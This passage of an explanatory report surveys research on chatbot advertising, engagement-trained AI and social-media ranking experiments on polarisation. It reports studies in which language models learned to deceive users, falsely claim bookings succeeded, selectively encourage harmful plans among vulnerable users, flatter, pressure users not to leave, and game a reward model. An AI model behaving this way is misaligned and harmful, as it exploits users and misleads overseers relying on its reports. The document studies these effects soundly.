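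The exact rates in both studies are uncertain because the researchers used an AI model to judge the answers. In the replication, GPT-4o labeled 47% of 1,000 flight recommendations as sponsored, while its smaller version labeled 71% of the same recommendations that way. The large fall after a request for a table appeared with both models.

### Making ads pay without spoiling the answer

Other researchers are trying to design chatbot ads that benefit both users and advertisers. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *NaiAD*, collected 58,999 answers containing ads and scored each on four measures. Relevance to the question and coherence represent the user's benefit, while how well the answer presents the brand and how likely people seem to click represent the advertiser's. Training a model on the best examples raised its scores for both sides.

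These measures leave out much of what matters to users. A smooth, relevant answer can still recommend an overpriced product, and an ad that blends in well may fool more people. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models connected questions to ads mainly by appealing to shared values, a similar lifestyle, similar craftsmanship or the user's emotions. In the emotional strategy, the model infers the feeling behind the question and presents the product as a source of relief. An ad like this could score well on all four measures while exploiting the user's distress.

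For *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 258 conversations and placed the same ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, with and without a label. People compared two versions at a time and said which they preferred, giving 18,576 judgements. The researchers used these judgements to calculate a score for each position. The four scores add up to 1, so a score above 0.25 means people favoured the position more than average.

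When ads had no labels, people preferred those late in the answer (0.35) to those after it (0.28), but said they would be more likely to click on an ad after it (0.33 compared with 0.20). When ads were labelled, the position after the answer ranked first for both overall preference (0.36) and clicks (0.37). Services that put labelled ads below their answers may therefore get the most clicks from the position that users like best. But this doesn't show that such ads earn as much as unlabelled ones, because people never compared the two. They also had to choose an ad to click, whereas in real life they could ignore both.

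Ai and colleagues also tested whether AI models could replace the human judges. Even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the two versions appeared in the opposite order. Zhang and colleagues used AI scores for most of their dataset and corrected them with human ratings of 684 answers. Companies that use an AI judge to decide whether ads are harming users would need similar checks, preferably with more human ratings.

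Auctions for ads in AI answers also differ in how far they let advertisers change the text. Ai and colleagues describe several designs:

- **Word by word.** Each advertiser has its own language model and bids for influence over the next piece of text. A hotel chain that bids more can push the answer further in its favour.
- **Whole answers.** The system combines advertisers' preferences about the complete answer.
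- **Segments.** The system retrieves an ad for part of an answer, based on its relevance and the advertiser's bid.
- **Separate insertion.** The system writes the answer first and then adds an ad.

In the first two designs, advertisers pay to influence the answer itself. These designs often require running a language model many times for one answer, so keeping ads separate can also save money. That advantage may not last, because researchers are developing auctions that write the answer and choose the ads together without a separate run for each advertiser.

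### What a company gives up by keeping ads separate

ChatGPT's ads currently appear outside its answers, so none of these experiments shows how its ads affect people today. They give a rough idea of what a company could gain by putting ads inside the answers. Suppose a shop's chatbot earned an extra $1 each time someone chose a sponsored product. At the rates in the e-book experiment, every 100 shoppers would bring in about $27 if the chatbot only put sponsored products first, $41 if it promoted them secretly and $61 if it promoted them without hiding it.

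The gain could be smaller outside the study, because the participants weren't spending their own money and might have resisted more if they had been buying a laptop or a pension. They also used the chatbot only once, in a study that took about 11 minutes, and regular customers might grow suspicious. But the gain could also be larger. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, while a real company could promote the products that best suited each person and paid it the most. Its customers could also have come to trust its advice over months.

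A company that tried this would risk losing users' trust if they found out. Fewer people kept their books after the debriefing, which suggests that some users would resent it. But few people noticed the concealed version, so the company would probably have more to fear from a leak, a regulator or an outside test than from its users.

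## Training experiments: what AI learns when rewarded for clicks, time or sales

The e-book and flight-booking chatbots promoted products because their instructions told or encouraged them to. An AI system could also become manipulative without such instructions if its developer rewards it for something that manipulation increases. Meta's test of its click-trained ad writer didn't show whether this had happened, but other researchers have trained systems on clicks, approval or sales and then checked what else changed.

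### Serving a taste or changing it

A recommender rewarded for what people do later can score well by showing them what they already want or by changing their preferences to ones that earn more clicks. For example, suppose an app shows a user one video on Monday and another on Tuesday. The user normally clicks on 50% of cooking videos and 30% of crime videos, but seeing a crime video on Monday raises the chance of clicking on another on Tuesday to 80%.

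| Monday | Tuesday | Expected clicks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooking | Cooking | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Cooking | Crime | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| Crime | Cooking | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Crime | Crime | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 |

A system that maximises only the next click shows cooking on both days. One that maximises the two-day total shows crime on both days, even though the user would rather have watched cooking on Monday. If the new taste lasts, the gap grows, and over ten days crime videos would bring 7.5 clicks and cooking videos 5.

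The clicks don't show whether the change was bad for the user. If the second kind of video were about chess, someone discovering a hobby could produce the same numbers.

### Toy recommenders

Training a system to care only about the next click can fail to avoid the problem, as *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed. The paper used a simple game in which cooperating lowers a learner's score by half a point now but adds a full point to its next round. A short-sighted learner should never cooperate, and ordinary training methods almost always produced learners that didn't cooperate.

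Adding population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, often changed the result. Learners that had cooperated in the previous round had higher scores at the time of comparison, so the method copied them. Selection therefore favored behavior that helped in later rounds, even though the reward was still short-sighted.

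Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site where seeing an article on a topic increased a user's interest in that topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Population-based training raised the recommender's accuracy sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so weaker systems might pass a safety test that stronger ones would fail. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, solved the problem in the simple game but not on the news site.

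Companies do something similar when they test several versions of a feed for a few weeks and keep the one with the most engagement. Even if each version predicts only the next click, the company may end up choosing the one that changed its users most.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to measure how recommenders change users' tastes. They simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected to see more of, and trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over a longer period. They scored each recommender's choices by the users' current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

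| Recommender | Current tastes | Starting tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but users got nothing of value from it by their original standards. The penalty largely solved this but reduced engagement by 30%, a loss that would matter to an ad-funded company.

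Carroll and colleagues designed an environment that rewarded changing users' tastes, and they noted that nobody had measured how often recommenders manipulate tastes in practice. Platforms do train recommenders for long-term engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that training on signals of longer-term interest significantly increased engagement and return visits in live tests. But users may have returned because the recommendations were better, rather than because the system had changed their tastes.

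Even a lasting change in what people watch doesn't prove that their tastes have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which draws on a field experiment, points out that temporarily showing people more of one kind of content also gives the system data about interests they already had. Their feeds can stay different after the experiment ends because the system now has that data.

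### Finding the 2% who can be manipulated

Language models can learn to manipulate users from thumbs-up ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training. The model talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it to produce more replies like the highly rated ones and fewer like the poorly rated ones, and repeated the process until its ratings stopped improving.

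They tested four situations:

- **Therapy.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, and approved of replies that encouraged them. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and those who tried it enjoyed it and rated later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the dangers.
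- **Politics.** The model already tended to agree with users' political opinions, and it learned to endorse even extreme ones.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy and politics tests, the model mostly gave users what they already wanted. The advice test is closer to the crime-video example, because the model got more reward by changing what users did next. Williams and colleagues admit that the advice test's set-up was unrealistic.

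At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then repeated the therapy test with only a small share of such users, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2% of all users, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It could still identify them from other clues when the descriptions didn't call them gullible, and it treated them the same way.

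A made-up example with 1,000 users, 980 ordinary and 20 vulnerable, shows why such a small group matters. Good advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of the ordinary users and 20% of the vulnerable ones. Harmful encouragement gets a thumbs-up from 5% of the ordinary users and 90% of the vulnerable ones.

| What the model does | Thumbs-ups per 1,000 users |
| --- | --- |
| Gives everyone good advice | 784 + 4 = 788 |
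| Encourages everyone | 49 + 18 = 67 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable users | 784 + 18 = 802 |

The model would score very poorly if it encouraged everyone, but it scores highest when it encourages only the vulnerable users. The gain is less than 2%, and a company looking at average satisfaction would see a slightly better product.

Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. Models trained with users of whom 2% were vulnerable scored about the same as the original model on tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing in ordinary safety training data improved these scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy test, even when it made up 75% of the data. Developers relying on the scores could have thought they had fixed the model.

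Another defence was to have a second AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking test it mainly changed the form of the manipulation. The model stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged people from making them in ways that were harder to recognise as harmful, such as asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

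When the researchers let the trained model write private notes before replying, the notes almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Such notes may not reflect how a model reaches its answers, but they suggest that a company can't rely on a model's own account to reveal that it is manipulating people. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour, though even these were small by today's standards.

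### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition for customers, voters and attention, which is closer to advertising. They trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 simulated people with different life stories chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

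Training made the models more successful. After training with text feedback, for example, Llama's sales pitches beat the untrained model's 55.9% of the time. Real people also preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%.

The trained models also produced more harmful content in most cases, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. One sales pitch claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A post about a bombing reported 80 deaths instead of 78. The table shows how often an AI judge flagged each model's messages before and after text feedback.

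| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| False claims in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist campaign language | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| False claims in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

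In their summary, El and Zou report a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media. This figure applies only to Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's rate fell. They also report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures seem to come from two different versions of Llama. The 14% figure is especially shaky because in two of its three scoring runs, the judge flagged 2.54% of the pitches both before and after training.

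The deception also can't explain most of the extra sales. After training on text feedback, Llama won about 59 more contests per 1,000 than it would have by chance, but only 26 of every 1,000 pitches were misleading. Even if every misleading pitch had won because it was misleading, more than half the gain would have come from something else. False claims seem to have been mostly a side effect of learning to write more appealing pitches, much as political chatbots became less accurate when researchers pushed them to produce more evidence.

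El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by details such as age, education and income. Misleading sales claims rose by 18% on average and populist language by 19%. False claims in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%. The results on sales claims and populism are therefore more convincing than the rest, though populist language isn't necessarily deceptive.

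### Later experiments on deception

*Moloch's Bargain* rewarded models for pleasing an audience. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) instead trained Qwen3 8B to get the best deal for itself in negotiations where one side knew more than the other. The model became more deceptive, although nothing in its reward favoured deception and a penalty kept it close to the original model. This supports the idea that deception can emerge from an ordinary commercial goal.

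Training on business results doesn't always make a model more deceptive, at least not quickly. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of such training raised the deception rate by only two percentage points, which could be due to chance. Longer training might have had more effect. In a separate test, training on examples selected for honesty made the model lie less often.

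*Evolving Deception* (2026) tested AI agents that competed to win bids. Explicit permission to deceive made them lie more often but didn't make them more successful. If that holds in real markets, a company that can detect lies could train its model to avoid them without losing many sales.

### What simulated users can't show

Experiments with simulated users can show that a model will learn to exploit a weakness in users if one exists, but not how common or serious that weakness is in real people. Williams and colleagues set the share of vulnerable users at 2% and wrote the instructions that made those users reward harmful advice. Their experiment therefore can't show whether 2% of ChatGPT's users would respond the same way, or closer to 0.02%.

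A simulated shopper also has no money to lose. It can't discover that the watch case isn't silicone, return it and leave an angry review. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish false claims, which might reduce the problem. In their test, real people found the trained pitches more appealing, but the test didn't check whether anyone would buy the product or be disappointed by it.

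The simulations could also underestimate the danger. Real users can become attached to a chatbot over months, while the simulated conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps, but the process was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm.

### Training on real users

Meta has trained chatbots for engagement with real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each new version, paid reviewers compared replies by how engaging they were. Meta trained a reward model on their choices, then used it to improve the chatbot. After launch, Meta tested eight versions on randomly chosen users for a week each, and seven increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and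 19.4% in the amount of use per active user.

Nie and colleagues also tried to predict users' own reactions, such as whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. They judged these predictions unsafe to use as direct rewards. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the character thanked them or said something nice, so a model trained on thumbs-ups would learn to flatter. Meta used the predictions only to help choose training examples.

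One version still learned to score well with the reward model without engaging users more. The reward model rated its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but real users spent slightly less time with it, and it used far too many emojis. Data from real users helped reveal this problem, but would be less effective at catching manipulation that keeps them chatting.

Some of the engagement gains had harmless causes. For instance, letting characters generate pictures on request made people use them 1.7% more regularly. The team tracked refusals, lecturing and repetitive phrases, and ran safety checks, but it reported no measure of manipulation. The study therefore shows that a large advertising company can train a chatbot to increase engagement, but not whether the training made the chatbot manipulative.

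Data from Anthropic suggest that real users sometimes reward replies that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for ones that could leave people with false beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. In some, Claude confirmed users' delusions of persecution, and in others it wrote all of a user's messages to a romantic partner. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations rated by users, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more thumbs-ups than average.

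Harmful chats can also be long. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and people who are already deeply involved may invite such messages. But a system trained to prolong conversations could learn from the pattern, whatever its cause.

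### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it praise users excessively and agree with bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened another reward that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its other tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

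This is the closest real-world parallel to the experiments by Williams and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence than a controlled test because OpenAI changed several things at once. Researchers also disagree about where flattery comes from. *Position* (2026), which calls for AI that serves people's well-being, argues that models learn to flatter when people reward them for affirmation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds instead that flattery arises mainly in earlier stages of training, when models learn from ordinary text and sample answers.

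A model can learn flattery from human writing, and later rewards can make the flattery worse. In the politics test by Williams and colleagues, the model agreed with users too readily before training on their feedback, and it became more extreme afterwards.

### Companions that don't want you to leave

Companion apps offer AI friends or partners. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of users in three of these apps said goodbye before leaving. Some companions responded with emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty for going. This works because people are used to saying goodbye to friends, and it would be rude to ignore a friend who seems hurt.

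The researchers found no emotional manipulation in Flourish, an app designed for mental health and well-being, which suggests companies can avoid it if they choose to. It is less clear whether the other companies deliberately designed their apps' manipulative responses, trained their models on engagement, or used models that had learned clingy behaviour from fiction and real conversations.

### Are ads the cause?

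ChatGPT had no ads when OpenAI released the flattering update, companion apps have relied heavily on subscriptions, and the chatbot that learned to deceive in negotiations earned no ad revenue. These cases count against the idea that advertising is the main cause of such behavior. A company can also reward its AI for approval and frequent use because it wants subscribers to renew or investors to see growth.

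Advertising can still make the incentive stronger, because extra use can earn money immediately rather than only through subscription renewals. Ad platforms also record huge numbers of clicks and reported sales, which they can use as training rewards without asking anyone for feedback. When sellers compete to write the most persuasive pitch, as in *Moloch's Bargain*, an ad auction lets the platform share in the winner's gains.

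These experiments changed what the AI was rewarded for, not how a company makes its money. To isolate the effect of ads, researchers would need to compare similar chatbots from companies with different sources of revenue, or follow one chatbot before and after its owner introduced ads. The second approach is now possible with ChatGPT, at least for OpenAI itself.

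## Platform experiments: engagement ranking and polarisation

Social networks ranked posts by engagement long before anyone trained chatbots on it, so researchers have been able to test the effects on real users. Critics often say that ad-funded platforms divide the public to keep people scrolling. This criticism combines three claims: that engagement ranking shows people more divisive content, that the content changes their attitudes, and that companies rank posts this way because they sell ads. The evidence about content is fairly strong for Twitter, now called X, and patchier for other platforms. Experiments on attitudes have produced conflicting results, and none directly tests the claim about ads.

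### How a feed scores posts

A feed works much like an ad auction. When someone opens the app, models estimate the chance that this person will like, share or comment on each post the platform could show. The platform multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results:

**score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …**

Engagement ranking puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

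The company chooses the weights, and they can matter as much as the predictions. When Facebook switched to "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, it gave a like one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30, according to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021. The table applies those weights to two made-up posts.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reaction | Chance of a substantial comment | Score counting only likes | Score with the 2018 weights |
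| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holiday photo | 20% | 4% | 1% | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Attack on a political party | 5% | 6% | 3% | 0.05 | 1.25 |

The photo scores much higher than the attack if only likes count, but the attack scores higher under the 2018 weights. An angry comment earns as many points as a friendly one of the same length, so a post can rise in the ranking because people are arguing in the comments.

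### What Facebook's documents said

Mark Zuckerberg presented the 2018 change as a way to show people more from friends and family and less passive video. He said he expected it to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. The documents suggested another motive, which was staff concern about a fall in comments and other interactions.

They also showed that Facebook's own researchers had warned of harmful effects on politics and news. Some European political parties told the company that they had begun posting more attacks because attacks now reached more people. One fix was already in use for political and health posts, but according to a 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend it if doing so would noticeably reduce interactions.

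Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Zuckerberg also said it was illogical to think the company promoted anger for profit, because advertisers don't want their ads next to angry posts.

A later change gives his argument some support. The *Washington Post* reported that Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity didn't fall. The old weight had apparently been promoting harmful posts without increasing use.

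Outside research is consistent with the warnings about politics. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found that posts about political opponents attracted especially many comments and reactions, above all the angry reaction. It suggests that the 2018 change may have helped such posts spread, but it didn't compare feeds before and after the change.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

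People who follow angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking. To separate the algorithm's effect from users' own choices, Milli's team compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023: the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for the user, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in a mixed order, with no label showing which feed each came from.

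Tweets the algorithm selected were 0.24 standard deviations more hostile towards the user's political opponents than those in the chronological feed. If hostility followed a bell curve, the average tweet selected by the algorithm would be more hostile than about 59% of those in the chronological feed. Among political tweets, anger was 0.75 standard deviations higher. Users also said the algorithm's selections made them feel worse about the other side.

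Users valued the algorithm's choices slightly more overall than the chronological feed, but they valued its political tweets less. Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. The model of the party host and the crisps predicts this gap between engagement and welfare.

Asking users what they want would only partly solve the problem. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's tweets by how much the user said they valued them, which reduced anger and hostility. But nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

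### Audits with artificial users

Two newer audits used AI-controlled accounts instead of volunteers. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had 1,120 such accounts browse X for 24 days from election day in November 2024. Each had a political outlook and background based on survey and census data. X's algorithm showed them more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than its chronological feed did. It didn't significantly amplify left-leaning posts, and it showed right-leaning accounts fewer of them.

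TikTok's recommendations depended more on the subject. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts, each with an interest in the flat-earth theory, vaccines, climate change, US politics or, for comparison, cooking. A language model selected videos that suited each account's interests and views. The account watched those in full, liked and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest. Most accounts ran for 16 days.

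TikTok mostly personalised feeds more strongly for cooking than for divisive topics, and it steered accounts interested in topics such as vaccines and climate change towards neutral videos. An engagement system that favoured division should have done the opposite. US politics was the exception, as TikTok reinforced accounts' interest in it and drifted towards videos opposed to right-wing politics, whereas earlier audits had found a drift to the right. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the US may explain the change.

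The audits show what the platforms would serve to accounts that behave in a certain way. Real users behave less consistently, and because artificial accounts have no attitudes, the audits cannot measure whether a feed changes users' attitudes.

### The 2020 election experiments

The largest tests of attitudes took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Meta ran them with outside academics, who had the final say over the analysis and the text. Participants consented, and the researchers changed some of their feeds for about three months.

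In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for some participants. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, people with the usual feed spent 73% more time on the platform than the average US monthly user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. Switching therefore cut their time by about a fifth (1.37/1.73 = 0.79).

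The change also reduced the number of uncivil posts people saw on Facebook by 43%, which suggests that Facebook's algorithm had been amplifying them. But it increased political content by 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by 69%. It had no significant effect on affective polarisation (dislike of people on the other political side) or on how far apart people were on the issues.

Another experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. This cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 31%. Participants knew less about the news as a result but were no less polarised. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) gives figures for time spent that imply a fall of about 5%.

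The third experiment tested the echo chamber idea. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced how much 23,377 Facebook users saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. The share of what people saw that came from these sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2%, and the average number of posts from them fell from 143 to 92 a day.

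Participants didn't change measurably on any of eight outcomes, including affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims. When they did see a like-minded post, they were more likely to engage with it than before. Their total time on Facebook didn't change significantly, which suggests that Facebook would have lost little by making the change for everyone.

Nyhan and colleagues offer several reasons for the lack of effect. Politics made up only about 7% of what the typical user saw, people also get information from television and friends, and attitudes are hard to change during a bitter election. They add that reducing exposure may not undo the effects of years of exposure. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a companion study that removed political ads, also found no detectable effects.

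### Did emergency measures spoil the comparison?

Around the 2020 election, Facebook temporarily changed its feed to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Critics later argued that these changes had distorted the chronological-feed experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* found that the changes had reduced misinformation in the control group, whose feeds used the algorithm. Readers could therefore have concluded that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protected people from misinformation, when the protection came partly from the temporary changes.

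Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* reports that Meta made 63 of these "break-glass" changes in 2020, and that the public doesn't know exactly when most of them applied or what they did. Meta said it had been open about them. Courthouse News reported that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced them publicly but the researchers hadn't discussed them widely. Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper that a different algorithm might have given different results.

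The objection most weakens the finding that untrustworthy content rose by 69% without the algorithm. It also weakens the findings on attitudes, but less so. If the emergency measures made the usual feed less hostile, switching to the chronological feed may have removed less hostility than it would in a normal year. The echo-chamber experiment is less affected because both of its groups had algorithmic feeds.

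### Moving hostile posts up and down

After 2020, researchers found a way to change feeds without a platform's help, using a browser extension that intercepts a site's posts and reorders them before they appear. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used such an extension on X in the summer before the 2024 election.

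A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. A post counted as hostile if it contained at least four of these. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of participants' feeds. Participants saw their normal feeds for three days. For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people finished the study.

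Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals that nearly reach zero. But if hostile posts had no effect, chance would produce two results this strong in the predicted directions only about once in 3,000 tries.

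Piccardi and colleagues compare the change to about three years of rising polarisation in the United States. The comparison makes a small shift, two degrees out of 100, sound larger than it is. They measured the shift the day after the experiment, so it may not have lasted. The changes in anger and sadness that people reported while scrolling had already disappeared by then.

Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If that is typical of X, a system that ranks posts by engagement could increase hostility simply by showing people more politics. The 2024 version of the paper found no significant effect on engagement. According to ScienceBlog, in the version later published in *Science*, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall.

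### Switching the algorithm on

Most feed experiments remove all or part of the algorithmic feed from people who have used it for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested the effect of switching the algorithm on. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and the experiment moved some of them to the algorithmic one.

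Switching on the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no such effect, although about three times as many people took part in that part of the experiment.

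The accounts people followed probably explain much of this difference. The algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People new to it began to follow conservative activists, and would still follow them and see their posts after switching to a chronological feed. This could also help explain why Meta's chronological feed didn't change attitudes.

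Another possible explanation is that the few people who choose a chronological feed may react differently to political posts. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other known differences, but couldn't rule out differences in personality.

Neither switch affected affective polarisation. The algorithm changed what people thought about Trump and Ukraine without making them dislike the other party more.

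### Six months of friendlier feeds

In the longest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried to design a better algorithm. Around the 2024 election, they used a browser extension to give 9,386 people either their normal Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or one of five alternatives. Some alternatives ranked posts higher if they showed compassion or careful reasoning, one added news from reliable sources, and others replaced political posts with ones that might appeal to both parties or challenge stereotypes about them.

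On average, the new feeds reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Two of the feeds had statistically significant effects by themselves, one that added news and one that ranked constructive posts higher and toxic posts lower.

The effect is tiny, and the evidence for it isn't overwhelming. Stray and colleagues had planned to examine ten outcomes, so even if the new feeds had no effect, there was up to a 40% chance that at least one result would be statistically significant. However, the estimated effects of all five alternative rankings were towards less polarisation, which slightly strengthens the evidence. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people who mostly used their phones saw little of the new feeds. If a platform adopted such a ranking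 for everyone, politicians and journalists might also start writing friendlier posts, which could increase the effect.

People reported slightly worse experiences with the new feeds, particularly with the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. Daily time on the desktop site fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X.

### Why the results differ

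| Experiment | Platform and length | What changed | Effect on affective polarisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, three months | Newest posts first | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook, three months | A third less from like-minded sources | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, one week | Fewer or more hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder towards the other party |
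| Gauthier and colleagues | X, seven weeks | Algorithm on or off | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, six months | Friendlier posts or more news | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

The length of the experiments doesn't explain the pattern, since the shortest and longest both found an effect. Sample size doesn't explain it either, since the echo-chamber experiment could have detected a change in affective polarisation of about 0.02 standard deviations among its participants, slightly less than the effect in the six-month study.

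The effect on polarisation seems to depend most on what the researchers changed. In the two experiments that reduced polarisation, they selected posts based on content, while in the other three they changed the order of posts or the sources they came from. Cutting like-minded sources on Facebook by a third lowered the share of uncivil posts only from 3.15% to 2.81%. Piccardi's extension removed about 91% of the hostile posts people would have seen, or nearly 10% of the whole feed. The two studies defined hostility differently, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain all of it. A chronological feed removed a lot of incivility, but it also added political and untrustworthy content that could have cancelled out the benefit.

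The platform matters too. About a third of the posts that Piccardi's participants saw were political, partly because the researchers had excluded people who saw very little politics. Politics makes up 7% of a typical Facebook feed, so even a large change to the ranking alters only a few political posts a day.

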